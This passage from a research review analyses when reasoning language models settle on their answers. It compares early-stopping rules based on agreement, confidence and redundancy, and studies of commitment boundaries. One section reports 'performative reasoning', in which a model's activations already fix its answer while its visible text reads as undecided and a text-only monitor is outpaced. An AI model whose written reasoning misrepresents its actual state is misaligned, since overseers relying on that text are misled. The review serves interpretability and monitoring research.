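These percentages come from an exploratory run with one model on MATH-500, in which every trace was cut off at 3,072 tokens. The trace that gave 154 at its last 62 cuts would have exceeded this limit. A wrong answer that forms late in a long trace was therefore unlikely to enter the sample, and 24.6% is probably too low for full-length traces. Mo and colleagues also note that the short agreement window used here tends to select unconverged answers. The sample consists of wrong stops, many of them in traces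 that could have gone on to a correct answer, so it does not show what share of wrong final answers were in place early.

### Waiting for longer agreement

An obvious remedy is to require more matching answers. Mo and colleagues tried this on all 3,420 traces from their two development models. They forced an answer every 128 tokens, did not allow stopping before token 512, and varied only the number of matching answers the rule required.

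| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the trace later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Waiting longer before stopping removes most of the placeholders, but it also removes most of the reduction in reasoning length, and about 7% of stops are still premature. When stopping required 12 matching answers, 216 stops returned an answer that the model would have changed if it had kept reasoning. In 155 of these cases, the model would have changed a wrong answer to the correct one, and in 45 it would have changed it to another wrong one. In only 16 did stopping keep a correct answer that the model would have replaced with a wrong one.

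Some of this imbalance is unavoidable. In this comparison, 93.3% of the finished traces were correct, so stopping early could spoil far more answers than it could fix. Mo and colleagues point this out, and they also count again, treating traces that hit the length limit as failures. The rule then corrects 57 answers instead of 16, still far fewer than the 155 it loses.

### 3,520 rules and a comparison with confidence

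Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 agreement rules to see whether better settings would have worked. The rules differed in how many recent answers they compared (from 1 to 30), what share had to match, how often they forced an answer and how early they could stop. Some also rejected answers with hesitation words or an implausible format.

They fixed three sets of limits before looking at the held-out data. Each set limits the average accuracy loss and requires a rule to save a minimum amount of tokens overall and some tokens in most of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. They counted the tokens in the forced answers against the savings. None of the 3,520 rules met any of the three sets of limits on the problems reserved for choosing a rule.

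They ran the same test on DEER, a method from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. DEER waits for a word such as "Wait", which often marks the boundary between two stretches of reasoning. It forces an answer there and computes a confidence score from the highest token probability at each of the answer's n positions:

C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_n)^(1/n)

If C exceeds a threshold, the reasoning stops. Otherwise the model continues from the boundary. With suitable thresholds, DEER met all three sets of limits.

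| Limits | Saving required | Accuracy loss allowed | Smallest loss of any agreement rule with that saving | DEER's loss and saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10% | 1.0 points | 2.7 points | 0.3 points, 28.2% |
| Balanced | 20% | 2.0 points | 6.2 points | 1.0 points, 29.6% |
| Token-efficient | 30% | 3.5 points | 11.8 points | 2.8 points, 31.9% |

The failure of every agreement rule is less decisive than it sounds, because the average gives equal weight to all 18 combinations, and each AIME combination has only six problems in this part of the data. One extra wrong answer in one AIME combination lowers the average by about 0.9 points, nearly all the loss that the conservative limits allow. When Mo and colleagues weighted all problems equally, the agreement rules still failed, but the best rule within the 1-point limit saved 9.1% of tokens, just short of the required 10%.

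The outcome also varied with the set of problems. On the larger training portion, 478 agreement rules met the conservative limits, and 364 of those also met them on the final test portion. None met them on the portion in between, which Mo and colleagues had reserved for selection. Some agreement rules therefore work on some sets of problems. The gap between agreement and confidence is the stronger finding, because DEER's chosen thresholds met the limits on all three portions and met the conservative limits on two models that weren't used to choose the thresholds.

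Unlike an agreement rule, DEER measures confidence, and it does so only at boundaries in the reasoning. Mo and colleagues separated these two differences by testing each signal at each set of positions.

| Signal | Where the rule forces an answer | Largest saving with at most 1 point lost | Best accuracy change at 10% saved | Best accuracy change at 20% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | the agreement rules' own positions | 0.2% | −2.7 points | −6.2 points |
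| Agreement | boundaries | 3.9% | −3.8 points | −10.2 points |
| Confidence | the agreement rules' own positions | 13.9% | +0.7 points | −3.1 points |
| Confidence | boundaries | 28.3% | +0.1 points | +0.1 points |

Switching from agreement to confidence improved accuracy at both sets of positions. Moving the agreement rules to the boundaries lowered accuracy, although it slightly increased the saving possible with little loss. The choice of signal therefore accounts for most of the difference. This fits the cases above, because a model can write 0 or D many times in a row while giving that answer only a modest probability.

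### Confidence has the same problem, less often

Confidence is a safe signal only at some thresholds. DEER's original threshold of 0.95 lost 5.9 points of accuracy in Mo and colleagues' test, more than any of their limits allow. The successful thresholds were between 0.97 and 0.995.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) ran an independent check in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, using five reasoning models and five benchmarks. They forced an answer after every reasoning step and found the first step at which each of two signals would have stopped the trace. The answer was wrong in 64% of stops based on three matching answers and 44% of stops based on a single answer with confidence above 0.95. Had the reasoning continued, the model would have reached the correct answer in about 55% of the wrong agreement stops and 42% of the wrong confidence stops. Confidence did better on both measures,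 but it still failed far too often to treat a confident early answer as final.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* reports that Qwen3 models tend to be too confident in their forced answers, so DEER also requires these models to follow the answer with the marker that ends their reasoning. On MATH-500, a version that used only this marker was more accurate than one that used only the confidence score.

Researchers also disagree about how badly agreement rules perform. Three groups reproduced Dynasor's rule with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and obtained very different results.

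| Reproduction | Accuracy, full traces | Accuracy, Dynasor's rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 64.2% | 68.2% | 16% |
| Min and colleagues | 58.0% | 45.9% | 37% |
| Mo and colleagues | 79.8% | 23.9% | 77% |

The benchmarks were not identical, but the large differences in savings suggest that the three versions stopped at very different points, and a rule that stops late does little harm. Mo and colleagues suggest that an easier benchmark partly explains Fu and colleagues' better results. This is probably not the full explanation, because Fu and colleagues' own tests include the same three benchmarks and the same 7-billion-parameter model. The interval between forced answers, the wording and the treatment of hesitation could all matter, but nobody has yet compared them directly.

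### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Min and colleagues address the problem by changing when a rule checks the forced answers. Their method, PUMA, first checks whether the reasoning itself has begun to repeat. A small model turns each reasoning step into a list of numbers representing its content, and PUMA compares each step with the one before. They trained the small model to separate steps that make progress from steps that restate or recheck earlier ones, because a step can use similar words to an earlier one and still advance the solution.

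PUMA forces an answer only when a step looks redundant. It then waits for the next redundant step and forces another. The reasoning stops if the two answers match, the first has a confidence above 0.98, and the second's confidence is at most 0.03 lower. As a fallback for traces that keep repeating themselves, a run of redundant steps after 50 steps can also end the reasoning if the best forced answer so far had a confidence of at least 0.8.

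PUMA would probably avoid many placeholders. A model that writes 0 while it is still setting up a trigonometry problem is producing new steps, so PUMA would not ask for the answer yet. Across five models, PUMA used an average of 26.2% fewer tokens than full reasoning, with about the same accuracy. Min and colleagues also removed PUMA's parts one at a time with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

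| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 0% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| PUMA without the redundancy check | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| PUMA without the agreement check | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| PUMA without the confidence check | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Liu and Wang's agreement rule alone | 35.1% | 81.9% |

The redundancy and confidence checks both reduce the savings, so some of their benefit may come from stopping later. The agreement check is easier to interpret because removing it changed the savings very little but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. This suggests that agreement adds some information beyond the other checks. Mo and colleagues' negative result is compatible with this because it concerns agreement used alone. They suggest using agreement as a precondition and basing the decision on another signal.

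However, these differences depend on few questions. The accuracies are averages over five equally weighted benchmarks, two of which are AIME sets with 30 questions each. PUMA's advantage over full reasoning comes entirely from those two sets, where it gained the equivalent of four questions. On OlympiadBench, which is much larger, it scored two points lower than full reasoning.

A trace that has become repetitive has stopped making progress, which can happen at a wrong answer as easily as at a right one. In the three models that Min and colleagues analysed in detail, between 53% and 68% of the fallback stops came on problems that the model got wrong both with and without early stopping. In these traces, the model kept repeating its reasoning without finding its mistake.

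### How much early conviction remains

Forcing a model to answer before it finishes reasoning creates much of the early conviction seen in its answers. If a curve shows a model repeating a wrong answer from the first tenth of its trace, the model may have committed to that answer, copied a number from the question or produced a stray letter. The curve alone cannot distinguish these cases, and in the labelled sample only about a quarter of the wrong agreements reflected real commitment.

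That quarter still matters, and Min and colleagues' figures suggest that real cases are not rare on harder benchmarks either. If 64% of first agreements were wrong and the trace would have corrected about 55% of those, roughly 29% of all first agreements were wrong and came from traces that also ended wrong. That 29% is an upper limit on early wrong convictions, because some of those traces may have ended on a different wrong answer, as with 52 and 154.

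Sometimes the model also already has what it needs to answer early. Yang and colleagues found that, of the MATH-500 questions a model eventually got right, it could already answer 60.8% correctly after a fifth of the reasoning steps. On GPQA-Diamond the figure was 35.1%, though guessing could explain part of that. They don't give the share of eventual wrong answers that were already in place at the same point.

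A few easy checks would make such a figure more reliable. A researcher could require that the early answer match the trace's final answer, have a plausible format and stay the same when the request for it is reworded. Later studies have also tracked the probability of each answer along the trace, or inserted a wrong answer to see whether the model keeps it.

These checks would remove false cases of early conviction, but they would not find real cases that forced answers miss. Wang and Zhu's example showed that a trace's outcome can be nearly certain while its forced answer is still an intermediate value. The same could happen when the final answer is wrong. If a model misreads a condition in its second sentence, nearly every continuation may lead to the same wrong total, while the forced answers change with each intermediate result.

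## The point at which a model settles on an answer

Researchers can estimate when a model settles on its answer by forcing it to answer after successive sentences of its reasoning and tracking how those answers change. The estimates range from before the first word of reasoning to just before the end of the trace. Much of this variation comes from differences in how the studies define settling and which traces they keep. Few of the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, and the clearest figures on wrong answers come from only ten short responses by one small model.

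### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for a single sentence that settles the answer. They ran three reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B) on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They forced an answer after each sentence of a finished trace and compared it with the model's final answer rather than the correct one.

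They also recorded a step confidence p_i, the probability behind the forced answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest single rise:

Δ_i = p_i − p_i−1

i* = the i with the largest Δ_i

If the confidence is 0.10 with no reasoning and then 0.15, 0.22, 0.85 and 0.88 after each of four successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. Confidence rises by 0.63 there, nine times the next largest rise.

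The size of the largest rise in confidence is the evidence that the model settled suddenly, since every trace has a largest rise. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence always stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values.

The boundary typically came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. These percentages also depend on how much the model writes afterwards. An answer reached at token 300 is 20% of the way through a 1,500-token trace and 60% through a 500-token one. Gemma's percentages may therefore be lower because it spends more tokens checking its answers, not because it reaches them sooner.

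Scalena and colleagues describe step confidence in their main text as the probability of whatever answer the model currently favours, but in an appendix as the probability of the first token of the final answer. The difference matters because a model can suddenly become confident in a placeholder answer. At least for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, though, the forced answer at the boundary matched the final answer in every trace they kept.

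A sentence that finishes the calculation and gives the result would produce this kind of jump. In such a trace, the boundary marks the end of the calculation, and the rest is checking. This differs from a model settling on an answer before working it out.

Many traces pass through other answers before the boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, these provisional answers had an average probability of 0.69. The provisional answers from two runs on the same problem had a median overlap of 71%, counting each distinct answer once. They probably overlap because separate runs pass through the same intermediate results. A confident provisional answer can therefore recur across runs without being the model's final answer.

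### What the text after the boundary does

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this on gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by changing a share of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they changed numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

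| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The model could still read the original calculation when the changes came after the boundary, but when they came before it, there was no later text that might have repeated the correct numbers. A fairer test would change the early numbers and keep the later text.

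Copying may also explain some of the changed answers before the boundary. If the boundary sentence states the answer once, changing 20% of the numbers has a one in five chance of changing that answer, and the model may then copy the altered number. This could account for up to about half of the 39% of answers that changed.

The later text can also affect the answer. Removing it entirely left the answer the same, but changing half of its numbers changed the answer 28% of the time, so the model evidently reads this text when it answers.

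A reader could not easily locate the boundary from the wording. Sentences starting with words such as "wait" or "but" were about equally common before and after it. For Qwen3-14B, about 12% of sentences began with "but" both before and after the boundary.

The boundary is also hard to detect while the model is still writing. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 traces to recognise the boundary from activations. When they stopped gpt-oss-20b's ZebraLogic traces at the point the probe indicated, this removed only 6% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

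### Which traces have a boundary

Scalena and colleagues kept a trace only if the model answered incorrectly without reasoning and the full trace raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5.

Taken literally, the second condition removes almost every trace that ends in a wrong answer. It keeps a trace only if the correct answer has a probability of at least 0.5 at the end, which makes it the model's most likely answer. The main exception would be a wrong answer that shares its first token with the correct one.

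Wrong answers seem to have remained in at least one experiment. In the test of early stopping, gpt-oss-20b's full traces reached the correct answer 80% of the time on MATH-500, so about a fifth ended wrong. Of the about 8,000 traces that the model wrote for MATH-500, one check covers 7,883, an analysis of trace length covers 4,366, and the 4.6-fold jump comes from 3,119. Scalena and colleagues don't say how many traces in any of these sets ended wrong.

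The boundary results are therefore mainly about correct answers that a model needed reasoning to reach. They do not show whether wrong answers form as suddenly as correct ones, or form earlier. Because the definition uses only the model's own final answer, it would work just as well for wrong answers, and a researcher could apply it to the excluded traces.

### Performative reasoning

Boppana and colleagues studied whether the text of a trace reveals how settled the answer is. They call reasoning performative when the model's activations already indicate its final answer but the text reads as if the answer were still undecided. To measure this, they compared probes and forced answers with a monitor, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that saw only the text so far. The monitor had to predict the final answer or reply that the text did not yet indicate one.

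On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were far more accurate than the monitor at the start. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised these patterns as the average difference in slope between the probe's accuracy curve and the monitor's.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

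A difference in slope measures how much faster one curve rises than the other, not the distance between them, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. The gap at the start is also wider because the monitor is told not to solve the question and to withhold a prediction when in doubt, while the probe can use anything in the activations, including any answer the question alone suggests to the model.

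Among DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller distilled versions, the larger models' final answers were generally easier to predict at the start of an MMLU-Redux trace. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe performed near chance at first and improved mostly in the second half of the trace.

The probe detected no indecision in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, where it gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. These traces contained fewer reversals, reconsiderations and sudden realisations than the others (0.020 per step compared with 0.045). This is compatible with Scalena and colleagues' findings, because they compared sentences within traces, whereas Boppana and colleagues compared whole traces. Hesitation seems to be more common when the model starts out undecided, but it continues after the model has settled on an answer.

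The probe's high confidence did not always last. One question was about the output of a Python 3 print statement. The probe's confidence in option B, which follows Python 2 syntax, climbed to 90% while the model went through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

Boppana and colleagues scored all three methods against the model's own final answer and do not report the timing separately for right and wrong answers. Their early-stopping test does measure accuracy against the correct answers. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. But a mistake that the probe predicts early does not lower the accuracy kept, because the full trace would have ended in the same mistake. The result shows that early answers are about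 as accurate as final ones, but it does not show that reaching an answer early makes it likely to be right.

### Answers that never change

The largest estimate of early settling comes from *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, which covers three Qwen3 models and four kinds of task: multiple-choice questions, mathematics, writing a search query and choosing a software tool. It dates the final answer by the last change in the forced answers A_0, …, A_n:

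t* = the largest i for which A_i ≠ A_i+1

If the answer never changes, t* is −1. Averaged over all datasets, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32% of questions. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

The average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. When the model had to choose a tool, its answer almost never changed, while about half of the multiple-choice traces had at least one lasting change. Multiple-choice and mathematics traces also contained about three brief flips each, in which the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. A smoothing rule removes such flips by accepting a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row. With k = 2, the sequence C, C, B, C, C, D, D contains one change instead of three.

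The mathematics results may overstate stability, because the recorded answer was only the single most likely token. In an example from Scalena and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's answers 49 and 420 begin with the same token, 4, so a record of only that token would miss a change from one to the other. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces with this problem. The smaller Qwen3 models would have the same problem if they also split numbers into digits, although most of the mathematics answers were reportedly short enough to fit in one token.

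Scalena and colleagues' sample would normally exclude every trace in which the answer never changes. Their first condition removes the trace if the constant answer is right, because the model already had it without reasoning, and their second removes it if the answer is wrong, because the correct answer never becomes the most likely one. The other study finds that most answers are in place before the reasoning starts, while Scalena and colleagues find that they usually appear partway through. Both findings could be accurate because the two studies describe largely different traces.

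The figures of 32% and 760 tokens come from comparing forced answers only with one another, so a model that gives the same option from beginning to end counts as having decided early, whether that option is right or wrong.

### Settling on a wrong verdict

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, do report some wrong answers separately. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple arithmetic questions with two possible answers and had it write a few lines before its verdict. At each token before the verdict, they calculated how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other:

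δ = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

Each probability is the sum over several phrasings of the answer. The commitment time is the first token at which the favoured answer is the one the model eventually gives, δ is at least 2 in absolute value, and the favoured answer does not change again before the verdict. A δ of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the point where the text first reveals the verdict.

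This avoids a problem with continuing the trace. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a greedy continuation from any point in a response reproduces the rest of it. Stability measured that way would always be 1, whether the answer was right or wrong.

In three of the four conditions, the question was whether the sum of four numbers is even, with changes to the wording of the prompt or the answers. In the fourth, it was whether the sum of two numbers is greater than the sum of two others.

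| Condition | Responses | Accuracy | Share that settled before the verdict | Mean position of the verdict (tokens) | Mean lead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 96 | 100% | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 |
| Even or odd, new prompt wording | 96 | 100% | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 |
| Even or odd, new answer words | 96 | 100% | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 64 | 84.4% | 96.9% | 36.6 | 31.1 |

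All 10 wrong answers came from the last condition, where 54 of 64 responses were right (84.4%). Zhang and colleagues report that in 8 of the 10, the model had settled on the wrong verdict in advance, by an average of 18.6 tokens. They conclude that the measure tracks what the model will answer, not whether the answer is true.

In this sample, right answers settled before the verdict more often than wrong ones, and about 14 tokens earlier on average. Of the 64 responses, 62 settled before the verdict. Eight of those were wrong, so the other 54 must include every right response. The overall mean lead of 31.1 tokens then implies a mean of about 33 for right answers. The verdict came at around token 37, so right answers typically settled within the first few tokens and wrong ones roughly halfway to the verdict.

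Ten wrong responses are too few to give a reliable rate. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 10 is about 49% to 94%. If settling were unrelated to correctness, both unsettled responses would be wrong by chance about 2% of the time, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The right and wrong answers also came from different questions, and the questions answered wrongly may well have been those where the two sums were close.

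Some of the lead comes from the format. The response had to have five lines, with the word "Verdict" just before the answer at the end, so the model sometimes had only fixed wording left to write. A repeat with a cleaner way of detecting the verdict found a shorter but still positive lead. Zhang and colleagues also altered the model's activations directly. This shifted δ but did not reliably change the verdict, so δ may reflect the model's preference without controlling the answer.

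### Late settling in addition

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, correct answers settle much later. The experiments use three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from the end of each successive training stage (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning). Each version wrote traces for 77 addition problems with four or six digits. All three then gave forced answers at many points in each trace, including traces written by the other versions.

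The share of answers that were correct and stayed correct at every later cut was only 0% to 18.8% halfway through the trace, 0% to 44.4% after 80% of it, and 40.0% to 84.4% at the end. The share depended on the number of digits, which version wrote the trace and which version answered.

The models could often answer correctly before any reasoning, but then answered incorrectly partway through and correctly again near the end. A smaller experiment with 100 two- or four-digit problems shows how large this drop in accuracy can be. The table gives the accuracy of forced answers without reasoning, answers after two-thirds of a trace, and answers after the full trace.

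| Version that answers | Version that wrote the trace | No reasoning | Two-thirds of the trace | Complete trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 99% | 19% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned | Reinforcement-trained | 99% | 22% | 96% |
| Reinforcement-trained | Fine-tuned | 98% | 20% | 91% |
| Reinforcement-trained | Reinforcement-trained | 98% | 17% | 95% |

The models probably did not lose the ability to add partway through a trace. When a model is asked for the answer at that point, it has just written a half-finished column of digits and may well give a partial result. Boppana and colleagues saw a milder version of this on MMLU-Redux. For the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of a trace than in the first, but the probes did not show the same drop.

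Requiring every later answer to be correct also makes the model appear to settle later. One stray wrong answer late in the trace moves the measured settling point past it, even if all the answers just before it were correct. Traces in a closely related part of the study had about 28 reasoning units, which leaves about 14 cuts after the midpoint. If a settled model gave a stray wrong answer at 3% of cuts, it would answer correctly at all 14 only about 65% of the time.

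The low percentages show that correct answers to these problems rarely stay in place from the midpoint onwards when the model must answer immediately. They are not evidence against early conviction in wrong answers, because this definition ignores wrong answers.

The smaller experiment includes some wrong answers that clearly formed during the reasoning. On ten problems, both versions answered correctly without reasoning, but the fine-tuned version wrote a trace with a wrong final answer. After reading the complete trace, the fine-tuned version repeated the wrong answer all ten times, while the reinforcement-trained version repeated it seven times and gave the right answer three times.

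### What the date depends on

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the boundary depends mainly on the model family, while Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the task. They probably differ partly because Scalena and colleagues filtered out easy questions that a model can answer from memory, and Boppana and colleagues' clearest contrast depends on questions of that kind.

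The point at which a single model settles on an answer can depend heavily on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct settled about 60% of the way to the verdict when deciding whether a sum was even, but only about 15% of the way when comparing two sums. A plausible reason is that the rough size of the numbers is often enough to compare two sums, while whether a sum is even depends on the last digit of every number.

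Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that settling points vary widely within one model and one benchmark, so knowing the model and benchmark does little to predict where the model will settle in an individual trace.

The point at which a model settles on an answer can depend on the definition used, even for the same trace. Suppose a model is forced to answer after each of eight sentences and gives 12, 46, 37, 46, 46, 46, 46 and 46. The probability of 46 is 0.45 after the fourth sentence, 0.50 after the fifth and 0.95 after the sixth, and stays high afterwards. The answer last changes at the fourth sentence, but confidence rises most at the sixth. Under the definition used for addition, 46 is stably correct from the fourth sentence if it is the right answer, but the trace never settles if 46 is wrong, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.

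Across different problems, answers that settle early do seem somewhat more likely to be right. Right answers settled earlier than wrong ones in Zhang and colleagues' small sample. In Mo and colleagues' much larger sample, the few traces whose forced answers never changed were almost always right. Differences in problem difficulty could explain both results. Ruling that out would require many traces for each problem that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, a definition of settling that treats right and wrong answers alike, and no filter that removes wrong answers.

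## Wrong answers fixed early or before the reasoning begins

Researchers can measure how often a model settles early on a mistake by starting with traces that ended wrong and working backwards. Mo and colleagues' figure of 24.6% describes wrong stops, but two studies from 2026 start from wrong final answers. The more direct one finds that about a third of one model's errors were in place by the middle of the trace. On some questions, a wrong answer is by far the most likely outcome before the model has written any reasoning.

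### Committed and persistent failures

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning failures into committed failures, in which the model takes a wrong path early and stays on it, and persistent uncertainty, in which it never settles on a path.

They looked for both kinds in the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. They sampled one trace per question and took its first T tokens, for six values of T between 128 and 2,048. At each token they computed five measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities and the gap between the two most likely tokens. The mean and maximum of each measure gave ten numbers per prefix. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers to predict whether the trace would end in a wrong answer.

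They scored the predictions by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged traces that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong traces that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing scores about the same as the failure rate, so 0.2 is chance if a fifth of the traces fail. The central quantity compares the opening with the full trace:

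Δ(T) = PR-AUC(first T tokens) − PR-AUC(full trace)

A positive Δ(T) means that the opening predicts failure better than the full trace. Because the full trace includes the opening, this happens only when the later tokens make the opening's signal harder to detect. Thoria and colleagues take it as a sign that the model's path was already set. They call a setting (one model on one benchmark) committed if some early window predicts failure better than the full trace, and persistent if none does. A committed setting is strong if the 95% confidence interval for Δ excludes zero, and weak otherwise. The table shows one example of each.

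| Setting | Δ(128) | Δ(256) | Δ(512) | Δ(2,048) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, LiveCodeBench (programming) | +0.045 | +0.056 | +0.007 | 0.000 | strong committed |
| Qwen3.5-2B, GSM8K | −0.008 | +0.005 | 0.000 | +0.002 | weak committed |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | −0.060 | −0.021 | −0.027 | −0.005 | persistent |

The results cover eight models and four benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench). Of 23 settings, 14 were committed and nine persistent. Thoria and colleagues split Gemma4-31B's MATH-500 results by difficulty, which accounts for four of the 23 settings. The same model can have different labels on different benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, was persistent on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond but committed on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench.

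Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions hold in 20 of the 23 settings, well above chance, but 14 of those matches were guaranteed. They predict a positive Δ for committed settings and also use a positive Δ to identify them. Some positive values will also arise by luck, because Δ is based on the best of six windows. If each window independently had an even chance of beating the full trace, at least one would do so 98% of the time. Overlap between the windows lowers that figure but doesn't remove the problem. The average advantage across the committed settings was only 0.013, and apart from the split combination just two were strong.

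The text of wrong traces gives some independent support for the persistent kind. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. On AIME 2024, the first substantial backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. Backtracking was also more widespread in wrong traces and continued later. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can infer the best explanation of evidence, also found more uncertainty and backtracking around the midpoint of wrong traces. Many wrong answers evidently come from models that are still changing course well into the trace.

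### Why this is only an indirect sign of commitment

Δ(T) compares how well the opening and the whole trace predict failure, without tracking the answer itself. The opening can be the better predictor for reasons unrelated to a settled answer. Suppose unfamiliar questions raise the average entropy of the first 200 tokens from 0.6 to 1.0, while the other 800 tokens average 0.4 on every question. The gap is 0.40 over the opening but only 0.08 over the whole trace, where random variation in the later tokens could easily hide it. If the model fails more often on unfamiliar questions, the opening will predict failure better, even if the wrong answer first becomes likely in the last line.

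This is a realistic concern because each question contributed only one trace, so right and wrong traces came from different questions. Bulut's early probe shows how misleading it can be to compare traces from different questions.

Some of Thoria and colleagues' results also suggest that a committed setting can contain many unstable errors. Gemma4-31B is weakly committed on GPQA-Diamond. Its single traces gave 43 wrong answers, but a majority vote over 15 traces per question was wrong on only 20 questions. If the two counts are comparable, the model's most common answer was right on about half of the questions it got wrong in a single trace. Those errors cannot have been fixed before the reasoning began, although they could have become fixed soon afterwards.

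The distinction would still matter for detecting errors, because voting cannot catch a mistake that the model makes in every run. For such mistakes, Thoria and colleagues suggest looking for uncertainty early in a single trace. If the model stays unsure, its runs should disagree, so voting is worth the extra computation.

One test of whether agreement among runs misses committed errors used GPQA-Diamond with Gemma4-31B and two models from persistent settings, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. In all three settings, agreement among 15 runs predicted errors much better than the uncertainty of one trace (a PR-AUC of about 0.78 compared with 0.42). Adding uncertainty to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the Qwen models. If agreement missed committed errors, the gain should have been largest for Gemma, but it was the smallest. All three gains were within the margin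 of error, so the test was inconclusive.

The paper also tests how often a system could skip the vote when a single trace looked confident. For Gemma, the most confident 30% of questions included none that voting got wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, they included about two of the 24 that voting got wrong. This fits the proposed difference between the kinds, but two questions are very little evidence.

### Dating a wrong choice from option scores

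Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, follow the wrong answer itself. They studied models that reason about images, using multiple-choice questions. They let the model finish its reasoning, kept the questions it got wrong, and cut each trace at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. At each cut they computed a score s(o) for every option o and converted the scores into probabilities:

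P(o) = exp s(o) / Σ exp s(o′)

The commitment time is the first cut at which the model's eventual wrong answer is the most probable option and remains so at every later cut. Pan and colleagues call commitment premature if it happens at or before the 50% cut. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this was true of 33.8% of errors, averaged over five sets of questions, so about two-thirds were not yet settled at the midpoint.

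An option can lead with a low probability. Before any reasoning, the correct option led the eventual wrong answer by 0.285 to 0.268 on average. After a quarter of the trace, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. If there are four options, an even split would give each 0.25, so neither lead amounts to a firm choice. Zhang and colleagues' measure of commitment required a probability of about 0.88.

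With five cuts, a wrong answer can also appear to be fixed early by chance. Suppose only two options are in contention and the lead at each cut is a coin toss. A wrong option that leads at the end would then also have led at both the 50% and 75% cuts a quarter of the time, not far below 33.8%. With four equally likely options, this would happen only 6% of the time. The rate of chance agreement depends on how many options were plausible, which Pan and colleagues do not report.

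They also don't report how often right answers were in place by the midpoint. If that figure were 70%, the 33.8% for wrong answers would mean that wrong answers settle much later. If it were 30%, right and wrong answers would hardly differ.

To test where the wrong answer got its support, Pan and colleagues replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one, while keeping the question and the trace the same. They then measured how much higher each option's probability was with the original image than with the replacements.

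| Text available to the model | Effect of the image on the correct option | Effect of the image on the chosen wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | +0.036 | +0.026 |
| Full trace | +0.074 | +0.015 |

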